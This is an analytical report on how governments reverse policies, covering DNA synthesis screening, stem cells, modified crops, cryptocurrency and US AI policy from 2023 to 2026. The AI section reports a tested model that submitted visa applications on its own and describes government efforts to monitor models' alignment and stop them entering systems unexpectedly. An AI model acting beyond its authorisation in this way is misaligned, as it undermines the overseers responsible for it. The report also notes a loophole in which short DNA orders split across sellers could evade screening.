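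The 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening survived President Trump's revocation of President Biden's AI order in January 2025. But nine days after the framework's requirements took effect, Executive Order 14292 directed officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that NIH said it would keep to the 2024 version, while other organisations stopped carrying it out. For those organisations, the rule was in effect reversed almost as soon as it began.

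The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order. It is stricter than the 2024 version in several ways, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Sellers must use screening software that a federal standards agency has verified, instead of vouching for themselves. Laboratory machines that print DNA must generally run only jobs the software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding.

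The new US rules on synthetic DNA will not be in full force until October 2027, two and a half years after the 2024 requirements started. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, points out that they exempt sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, so a determined buyer could order short pieces from several sellers and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The rules also do not cover private buyers, and a future president could revise them alone. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market by law.

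### Embryonic stem cells

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Researchers destroy embryos to make these cells, and Bush objected to this on moral grounds. The limit lasted 7 years 7 months, until President Obama removed it on 9 March 2009, 48 days after taking office.

The end of Bush's limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research isolates the effect of an election unusually well. Bush vetoed bills to loosen the limit in 2006 and 2007, which shows that it depended on the president and that Congress would have dropped it sooner. No accident or competitiveness shock occurred in early 2009, when Obama lifted it. The main scientific news had weakened the case for using embryos, because in 2007 researchers turned ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic ones.

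However, the change of president mattered more than the change of party. John McCain, Obama's Republican opponent in 2008, had also voted to loosen the limit, so it might well have ended even if he had won. The case is also a poor guide to technology risk, because the dispute was about the moral status of embryos, which scientific evidence is unlikely to settle.

Since 1996 Congress has included in its annual spending bills a clause that bars federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed, and presidents of both parties have signed it. Obama's order had to work around the clause by funding research on cells that others had derived with private money. In August 2010, a year and five months after the order, a federal judge blocked the new funding as a breach of the clause, but an appeals court overruled him in 2011. Although the clause lapses each year, it has lasted far longer than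 the presidential decision, probably because renewing it takes no special effort and removing it would start a fight over the whole bill.

### Modified crops in Europe

New safety evidence does not reliably lead governments to relax their rules, and the European Union (EU) did not relax its rules on genetically modified crops in response to it. In October 1998, the EU approved its last crop before a long halt. In June 1999, several governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified food. Ministers stopped using the approval procedure, although it remained in force and no law imposed the halt.

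The halt ended in May 2004, after 5 years 7 months, when the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn. The labelling and tracing rules had just come into effect, which met the governments' stated condition. The United States, Canada and Argentina had also challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a panel there later ruled that it had caused undue delay. The case may have hurried the Commission, but the new rules were already well advanced when it began.

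The change applied mainly to imports. The EU has since approved hardly any modified crops for planting, and its farmers still grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and most did so in all or part of their territory.

Evidence was plentiful throughout. In 2010 the Commission summarised more than 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. Similar findings had helped to loosen the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, because an agency run by scientists could act on them. In Europe, approvals went to national ministers, who usually failed to reach the required majority for or against. Many European voters also disliked modified food and saw little benefit from crops that mainly saved farmers money. Reassuring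 evidence lowers H, but it does little to change a policy that people support for other reasons.

#### Gene editing in the EU and England

Newer techniques, such as CRISPR, can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Breeders hoped that the EU's 2001 law on modified organisms would not cover plants edited this way, but on 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did. The law exempted older methods of causing mutations, such as radiation, because they had a long safety record, and the judges held that the new methods had none. The court was interpreting the law and did not find that edited plants were dangerous.

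The Commission proposed to change the law on 5 July 2023, 4 years 11 months after the ruling. By then the EU's food safety authority had found no new hazards in small edits of this kind compared with conventional breeding. The Commission also argued that new crops would help farmers cope with drought and use fewer pesticides, and that Europe risked falling behind countries that had already relaxed their rules. China's progress in biotechnology has since strengthened that last argument. The French food safety agency questioned the scientific basis for the proposed line between lightly and heavily edited plants.

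Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025, two years and five months after the proposal and seven years and four months after the ruling. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from the risk assessment and most of the labelling required for modified crops. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides will not qualify. Both sides still had to adopt the text formally in 2026, and its main provisions apply two years after it enters into force, so breeders cannot use the exemption before 2028. The deal reverses the 2018 position for the plants it exempts, while heavily modified crops stay under the old law.

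Britain inherited the court's ruling and then left the EU. Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in March 2023, 4 years 8 months after the ruling. The Act exempts plants and animals with changes that could have arisen through traditional breeding, but covers releases and sales only in England because Scotland and Wales kept the older rules. The government's scientific advisers had the same kind of evidence as the EU's. The difference was that a British government with a large majority faced fewer veto points, because it did not need the consent of 27 countries.

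The Act's quick passage achieved less than it seemed to, because the regulations for plants took effect only in November 2025, 2 years 8 months after the Act and a few weeks before the EU reached its deal. Labour, which had replaced the Conservatives in the meantime, could have left the Act unused by never issuing the regulations. It issued them in May 2025, which is better evidence of a consensus between the parties than the original vote. In the same month, Britain and the EU agreed to negotiate a deal under which Britain would follow EU food and plant-health rules, so the future of England's exemption may depend partly on the EU rules it was meant to avoid.

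## Cryptocurrency: enforcement, bans and sudden acceptance

The United States reversed much of its cryptocurrency policy in less than six months, whereas European governments needed more than seven years to agree on looser rules for gene-edited plants. Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can trade without a bank, because many computers keep a shared record of who owns what. Regulators worry about fraud, money laundering and losses that could spread to ordinary banks.

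The two American parties once differed little on these risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, sued the token company Ripple in December 2020, when a Trump appointee chaired the agency. Trump said in 2021 that bitcoin seemed like a scam. In March 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to study the risks and benefits of digital assets. Three weeks later the SEC's staff issued SAB 121, an accounting bulletin on companies that hold tokens for customers.

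In November 2022 FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Congress passed no law in response. The SEC instead applied older securities law, and in June 2023 it sued the exchanges Binance and Coinbase for operating without registering. American policy after FTX was therefore mostly lawsuits and staff guidance, which new leaders at the SEC could drop.

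### Undone between January and May 2025

| Measure | Began | Ended | Days | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on digital assets | 9 March 2022 | 23 January 2025 | 1,051 | President Trump |
| Accounting bulletin SAB 121 | 31 March 2022 | 23 January 2025 | 1,029 | SEC staff |
| Lawsuit against Binance | 5 June 2023 | 29 May 2025 | 724 | SEC |
| Lawsuit against Coinbase | 6 June 2023 | 27 February 2025 | 632 | SEC |
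| Tax rule on decentralised brokers | 30 December 2024 | 10 April 2025 | 101 | Congress and President Trump |

Trump revoked Biden's order three days after returning to office. This had limited effect, since in 2022 agencies had already delivered most of the reports the order called for. The main change was that Trump forbade agencies to create a digital dollar issued by the central bank, whereas Biden had asked for urgent research into one.

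The accounting bulletin had more practical effect. It required companies that held customers' tokens to record a liability for them and a matching asset on their own balance sheets, as Mayer Brown's *SEC rescinds crypto asset accounting guidance* (2025) explains. Banks usually have to hold more capital when their balance sheets grow, so few wanted the business. The SEC withdrew the bulletin on the same day as Trump's order, according to its *Staff Accounting Bulletins* page. Companies now follow ordinary accounting standards for possible losses.

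Both houses of Congress voted to repeal SAB 121 in May 2024, months before the election, but Biden vetoed the repeal, as Kimpel recounts in *SEC Withdraws Crypto Accounting Bulletin*. The Senate vote was 60 to 38, with a dozen members of the Democratic caucus in favour. The SEC had already eased another restriction on crypto in January 2024, when it allowed investment funds that hold bitcoin after an appeals court found its reasons for refusing them inadequate. The election removed a president who was blocking a repeal that Congress wanted, which helps explain why the SEC withdrew the bulletin so quickly.

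### What a later government could restore

Congress wrote two of the 2025 changes into law, and both would be hard to undo. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July, 179 days into his term, covers stablecoins, tokens that issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash or similarly safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish their reserves monthly. The Act takes effect by January 2027. It created federal duties for issuers where few had existed, so it isn't simply deregulation. It passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, and a repeal could not pass unless many Democrats changed their minds.

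The tax rule would have required some services that help people trade on decentralised exchanges, where no company holds the tokens, to report their users' sales to the tax authority from 2027. Congress overturned it through the Congressional Review Act, which bars the tax authority from issuing a similar rule. Seventy senators voted for the repeal. The rule lasted 101 days because the Treasury published it three weeks before a hostile administration took over, and no service had to comply with it.

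A new president could replace Trump's order by signing another. The withdrawal of the accounting bulletin would be harder to reverse in full. The SEC's staff could reissue the bulletin for exchanges, but the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed within six months of the withdrawal, stops regulators from requiring banks and trust companies to list customers' tokens as their own liabilities.

The SEC dropped its lawsuits against Binance and Coinbase "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claims again. A future SEC could still return to strict enforcement and sue either company over later conduct.

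Companies wanted firmer rules than enforcement decisions, which NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes as changing with control of the White House. The Clarity Act would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of it. The House passed the bill by 294 to 134 on 17 July 2025 (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). It then stalled over whether to let officials own crypto businesses and whether to let stablecoin holders earn interest.

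On 15 September 2026, 425 days after the House vote, the Senate refused to take up the bill. *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed, with all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed. One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched his vote as a procedural step. In November Democrats won both chambers. The bill expires on 3 January 2027, and in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thinks a Democratic rewrite in the next Congress is more likely than passage before then.

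Trump appoints the SEC's leaders and can veto anything the new Congress passes until January 2029, so the lenient enforcement policy will probably last until then. After that, it depends on who wins the presidency, but the GENIUS Act would remain law under a new president unless Congress changed it.

### What the industry's money bought

Organised industry money can speed up a reversal by making a rule dangerous to defend. Repeal then does less political damage, which lowers R in the earlier inequality. Few industries have tried this as openly as crypto did in 2024. By August, crypto companies had supplied 48% of the $248 million that corporations had given to influence that year's federal elections, according to Axios' *Crypto is dominating corporate election spending* (2024), which cites a count by the consumer group Public Citizen.

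Most of the money went to Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Sludge's *The crypto industry could decide the fate of the Senate* (2024) lists its largest donors as Coinbase, with about $86 million, Ripple, with $45 million, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, with $44 million. The SEC was suing Coinbase and Ripple at the time. Federal Election Commission (FEC) records show that Fairshake raised $204 million in the first 21 months of the two-year election cycle. Its Republican affiliate spent $57 million on campaigning and its Democratic affiliate $34 million. These figures partly overlap because Fairshake funded the affiliates.

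The largest sum went to Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee and distrusted crypto, was seeking re-election. BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto’s political money cannon still has millions to deploy* (2024) reported that Fairshake's Republican affiliate spent about $40 million supporting his opponent, Bernie Moreno, who erased a six-point deficit while the advertisements ran. Moreno won 50.1% to 46.5%.

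Brown might have survived without the $40 million in crypto-funded advertisements, but nobody can tell from the result, because other groups also spent heavily. One Democratic group, WinSenate, spent $72 million against Moreno, according to ProPublica's *Win Senate Independent Expenditures* (2024). News From The States reports that Brown's own campaign spent more than three times as much as Moreno's, while Republican groups outspent Democratic ones by over $75 million. Without the crypto money, the Republican groups would still have had an advantage of about $35 million. Trump also carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown lost despite running well ahead of his party's presidential candidate.

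The industry's overall record is even weaker evidence, because it mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, points out that 82% of the 2024 candidates endorsed by the advocacy group Stand With Crypto already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

The industry spent more in 2026 than in 2024, with less success. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, despite more than $60 million in crypto spending against him, according to Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. They put the industry's total at about $200 million and report that Fairshake won 29 of the 34 races it spent on, with several not yet called. White finds nine losses in twelve races, but the two counts can both be right because White includes money from AI companies and counts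 only competitive races called by the next morning. Brown's loss in 2024 and win in 2026 may also have had little to do with crypto, since 2024 was a good year for Republicans in Ohio and 2026 was a good year for Democrats nearly everywhere.

Money may affect what candidates say more than whether they win. BNN Bloomberg noted that crypto groups stayed out of Nevada's 2024 Senate race, yet both candidates added friendly language about crypto to their websites. Lang and Price connect the 2024 spending with the stablecoin law because the spending helped elect dozens of the lawmakers who passed it. But some Democrats had voted against SAB 121 before the November 2024 election. They may have feared Fairshake, heard from constituents who owned tokens, or thought the bulletin was bad accounting.

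The threat of election spending stopped working on the Clarity Act. Davis-Diver (2026) observes in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the industry had spent $206 million on that year's elections by September 2026, yet not one Democratic senator voted to advance the bill. She attributes this partly to anger over the Trump family's crypto businesses. Those businesses also make Trump's own change of mind harder to explain, because donors, voters and private profit all gave him reasons to support crypto. He courted crypto donors in the 2024 campaign and promised to dismiss the SEC's chairman, and his family launched a crypto venture in September 2024.

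The money probably helped convince politicians that they had little to gain from being strict on crypto. It had much less influence once the issue became a quarrel about the president.

### Reversals without a change of government

If reversals required elections, governments that stayed in power would keep their policies. India, El Salvador and China all provide counterexamples.

On 6 April 2018 India's central bank told banks to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrencies. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 698 days later, on 4 March 2020. Voters had re-elected the government in between. The judges accepted that the central bank had the power to act, but found the ban disproportionate because the bank had not shown that crypto businesses had harmed any of the banks it supervised. American judges had objected to the chlorpyrifos and asbestos bans on similar grounds. The Indian government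 remained wary of crypto, and in 2022 it imposed a 30% tax on crypto gains.

El Salvador reversed its policy and became more cautious. On 8 June 2021, under President Nayib Bukele, its legislature made bitcoin legal tender and required businesses to accept it if they had the technology to do so. On 29 January 2025, 1,331 days later, Bukele's party amended the law to make acceptance voluntary and to stop people paying taxes in bitcoin. Bukele had won re-election in a landslide a year earlier, so he faced no pressure from voters to change the law.

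The pressure came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had urged El Salvador to drop bitcoin's legal-tender status since at least January 2022. Bukele had refused. In December 2024 they agreed on a $1.4 billion loan, about 4% of the country's yearly output, on condition that the government scale back its bitcoin policy. The legislature changed the law six weeks later, and the IMF's board approved the loan in February 2025.

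An outside lender has this influence only when a government needs the money, and Bukele had resisted for nearly three years. The policy was also easy to give up because few Salvadorans had a reason to defend it. In surveys, more than nine in ten said they hadn't used bitcoin for a purchase in the past year. Bukele kept the part he cared about, continuing to announce bitcoin purchases after the loan began.

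In September 2017, regulators in China, which has no competitive national elections, banned companies from raising money by selling new tokens and forced local exchanges to close. On 24 September 2021, 1,481 days after the first ban, they declared all business in cryptocurrencies illegal. This tightened the existing policy, but China did reverse its position on "mining", the energy-intensive computing that creates new bitcoins. Its planning agency proposed phasing out mining in April 2019, dropped the idea that November, and ordered a phase-out in September 2021. Officials cited financial risk and wasted energy. Enforcement was incomplete, and researchers at Cambridge estimated that by early 2022 China again hosted about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining.

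The European Union kept its regulation on crypto-assets, MiCA, after the European Parliament moved to the right in the June 2024 election. MiCA dates from 31 May 2023, but most of it did not apply until six months after the election. It requires companies to get a licence, keep customers' tokens separate from their own and publish information about the tokens they issue. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving supervision of crypto companies from national authorities to an EU one, which would amend the law but keep its main requirements.

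MiCA has survived for only three and a half years, which is little evidence of how long it will last. But it has protections against reversal that American policy after FTX lacked. Changing it takes the consent of the European Parliament and a large majority of member states, and a company that has paid for a licence has reason to want its rivals to need one too. America's embrace of crypto also did not persuade the EU to loosen its rules. Officials at the European Central Bank worried that dollar stablecoins would displace the euro, and some asked for tighter limits on them.

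## United States federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

American policy on AI risk has changed direction twice since 2023, and only the first change followed an election. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Sixteen months later he asked AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before release, and by December 2026 six companies had promised him they would hire outside safety auditors. Both presidents acted through orders and pledges, which are the easiest policy instruments to undo.

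| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 on AI safety | – |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes it | 448 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179 on AI "dominance" | 3 |
| 3 June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute gets a new name | 131 |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI action plan | 50 |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off an order on advanced models | 302 |
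| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a milder version, Order 14409 | 12 |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign an accord | 119 |
| 3 December 2026 | The companies accept deadlines | 65 |

### Biden's order and what outlived it

Order 14110 placed its main duty on the companies building the largest models. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any developer had used by then, had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the company's protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

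Most of the order's other provisions gave tasks to government agencies. The agencies had to write testing guidelines, study the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons, look into discrimination, privacy and jobs, and control their own use of AI.

The two parties did not agree on Biden's AI order for long, if they ever did. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, less than nine months after he signed it. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a week before a cheap new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors, so the revocation can't have been a response to DeepSeek. It looks more like the reversals of the union-notice orders each time the presidency changed parties than like the collapse of a shared position.

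The reporting duty ended with the order. Commerce had collected some information from companies in 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. If it had, the new administration would have had to go through notice and comment to repeal the rule.

Duties on the government itself lasted longer. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on agencies' use of AI with its own version, which kept the chief AI officers, the public lists of AI uses and the requirement to test systems before using them for high-impact decisions. A pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power continued, and the framework for screening DNA orders remained for a few months. Agencies had also finished most of the one-off reports and guidelines before the order was revoked. Biden's cryptocurrency order was likewise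 revoked after officials had already done work under it.

Another part of Biden's policy survived because it had never depended on the order's reporting requirement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, voluntarily agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. Even under Biden, the law required companies to report their own test results but not to give the government access to their models.

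### A new aim in 2025

Order 14179, issued three days after the revocation, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security, according to the text CustomsMobile reproduces. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with this aim. He gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

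In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind another Biden rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and that it would not enforce the rule before rescinding it. Companies had been due to start complying two days later. The chemical accident rule and the policy on pathogen research had also lost their main requirements before anyone had to comply.

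On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and kept making voluntary testing agreements with companies. It would focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The institute counts as having survived under Lewis's test for agencies, which doesn't treat a change of name alone as the end of an agency.

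The action plan appeared on 23 July. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* describes it as "a policy vision that put few guardrails on OpenAI and others". The White House also tried to keep states from passing their own AI rules. But the plan called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national-security risks.

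In 2025, the Trump administration removed the only compulsory part of Biden's AI safety policy but kept the testing body and the principle that government should examine powerful models for security risks. The policy of 2026 developed from these. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) repeats a common summary that is therefore too strong, describing the administration's first year as "systematically dismantling every meaningful AI safety effort" that Biden had built.

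### Anthropic, Mythos and the cancelled order

The first large federal intervention of 2026 punished Anthropic for being too restrictive. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military work. Anthropic went to court and was still contesting the designation in June (*Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30 day government review*, 2026).

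In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the model so good at exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own systems. Officials now had an existing product to consider, where before they had only forecasts of dangerous AI. In the earlier inequality, this sharply raised H, at least for one kind of harm.

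By early May the White House and the National Security Council were negotiating with the leading companies over new oversight. Axios reported that the companies were cooperating, partly "to avoid more draconian steps". They also wanted defenders to get the new security tools before attackers did.

The president's advisers disagreed about how far to go. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, drawing on anonymous sources in Politico, describes three camps:

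- David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, favoured innovation and light rules.
- Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons.
- Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

The course of events fits this account, though anonymous accounts of White House quarrels tend to flatter their sources. In early May the administration was considering a system in which companies might need a government "green light" to release advanced models, according to Politico reporting recounted by the Miami Herald. A later draft asked for voluntary access for 90 days. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, then on 2 June signed a version with 30 days, close to what Wiles and Bessent had wanted.

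EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry had argued the longer window would slow product releases. Politico called the cut "the AI industry's latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Shortening the window may have been the only large change. An editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Either that draft already had the shorter window, or little besides the window changed. The bigger concession came earlier, when the idea of mandatory approval was dropped.

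### The two orders compared

Trump's June order, number 14409, is much narrower than Biden's. The table lists the main provisions of both. The entries for Trump's order are based on the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Subject | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
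| Who decides | Commerce could revise the published threshold | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What developers do | Must report on training, security and safety tests | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Legal force on companies | Defense Production Act | None |
| Licence to release a model | Not required | Not required, and the order's section on models authorises none |
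| Dangers addressed | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and models that evade human control | Cyberattacks |
| Computing clusters | Owners of the largest must report them | No provision |
| Infrastructure | Yearly risk assessments by sector | A clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and better access to defensive tools |
| Civil rights, privacy, jobs | Tasks for many agencies | No provision |
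| Agencies in charge | Commerce and many others | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA |

The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, and not necessarily before public release. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The arrangement resembles what Anthropic had already done with Mythos, except that officials get access first.

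Trump's later order is better designed in one respect, because it classifies models by what they can do. A threshold based on computing power weakens unless it is updated, since developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. But the benchmark in Trump's order is classified, so nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether officials applied it to a particular model. A model with alarming biological skills but ordinary hacking skills also would not qualify.

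Ten days after the order was signed, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that AI safety was not the centrepiece. The order gives no role to CAISI, the body with the most experience of testing models, and a Commerce spokesperson would not tell Axios why. The order requires officials to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent, but the NSA decides which models qualify. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then in court with one of the main AI developers.

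The order did not reverse the policy of 2025. It left Order 14179 in force and opens by praising the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. It also requires no company to report anything, so it did not restore the main requirement of Biden's order. It does resemble the voluntary testing agreements of 2024. Administrations of both parties have now asked to see powerful models early without requiring companies to show them. This narrow common ground is the nearest thing to a federal consensus on AI risk.

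On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order adopting a voluntary approach, the administration issued an export directive to Anthropic. The directive bypassed that approach, because export law is binding and officials can apply it to a single company without writing a general rule.

### From "hoax" to accord

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later he signed a document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories described certain controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*).

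The accord has four parts:

- Each company sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend, during training and use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports.

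Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Biden obtained similar pledges from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, in July 2023 and issued his executive order three months later. Trump's accord also leaves open the possibility of formal rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

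Trump did not sound likely to take it. On the day he signed, he rejected calls for "guardrails" and said of AI that "we can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot". He was equally unenthusiastic about a channel for handling AI incidents that the United States and China had agreed to set up the week before, and asked why he would want to do anything while America was ahead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a large advantage can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead. Trump, at least in public, treated America's lead as a reason not to add them.

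Since the summer, companies had disclosed hacking incidents involving their own models, and on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slowdown. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the White House meeting was also meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

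The same day, Trump signed a separate order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It kept the existing legal definition and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order changes nothing about safety, although a new statutory definition could affect which systems a law covers.

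### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair. The vice chairs come from the Defense Department, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.

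A mishap at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force has no legal powers, but it can still threaten the companies because they sell to the government, need its approval for some exports, and have seen Hegseth's department try to shut Anthropic out of military work.

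The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and they agreed on some. Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", in an original report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
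| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to have independent board members meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The wording leaves much open to interpretation. The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The controls are to monitor "critical areas" that the parties have not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies set their own minimum standards. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's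 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Even so, the promise has a deadline, which makes it easier to check. By February 2027, outsiders should be able to find out whether each of the six named companies has hired an auditor.

### Safety oversight or control for security

The Trump administration arguably rediscovered AI safety in 2026, though the evidence is mostly from the autumn. In June officials were worried about people using AI to break into computers. By September they were asking companies to monitor whether models behaved as intended, and by October they wanted to hear about models that had acted on their own. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress cites, distinguishes risks from misuse, risks from malfunctions such as misalignment and loss of control, and risks to society as a whole. The June order covers some misuse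 risks. The accord extends to malfunctions, which federal policy had hardly addressed since Trump revoked Biden's order.

The rival reading is that the administration wants control over powerful AI for security purposes and exercises it case by case. This fits the first half of the year very well. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic for refusing certain military uses, a move unrelated to making AI safer that arguably made it less safe. The June order put an intelligence agency in charge of a secret threshold. Ten days later the government dealt with Anthropic through an export directive. Pompilio cites the title of Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the period, "AI Governance by Phone Call", which describes this method well.

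Each reading leaves some facts hard to explain. If the administration had simply returned to safety oversight, why it left CAISI out of the June order and why Trump dismissed the danger two weeks before signing the accord are unclear. If it cared only about control, it had little reason to ask for board committees and outside auditors, which give officials neither power over a model nor access to one. The task force came back in December, a month after the vote, and added dates, which counts against the cynical explanation that the White House asked for these measures only because they were easy and looked good before an election.

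The second reading explains more, particularly about who holds power and how they use it. In the autumn, the government widened the list of dangers it takes seriously, a real change from 2025, but it created no duties that a court could enforce. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected in September to putting "so much faith in self-policing". The December deadlines do not address that objection, though they would begin to if the White House took action against a company that missed one.

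Case-by-case control also disadvantages the companies that won the shorter review. Without a fixed rule, they can't plan for a designation, directive or warning prompted by a single incident, and they have no standard to cite when officials treat a competitor more leniently. Some companies may therefore come to prefer a statute, as crypto firms did after years of lawsuits.

### Turns without an election, and the new Congress

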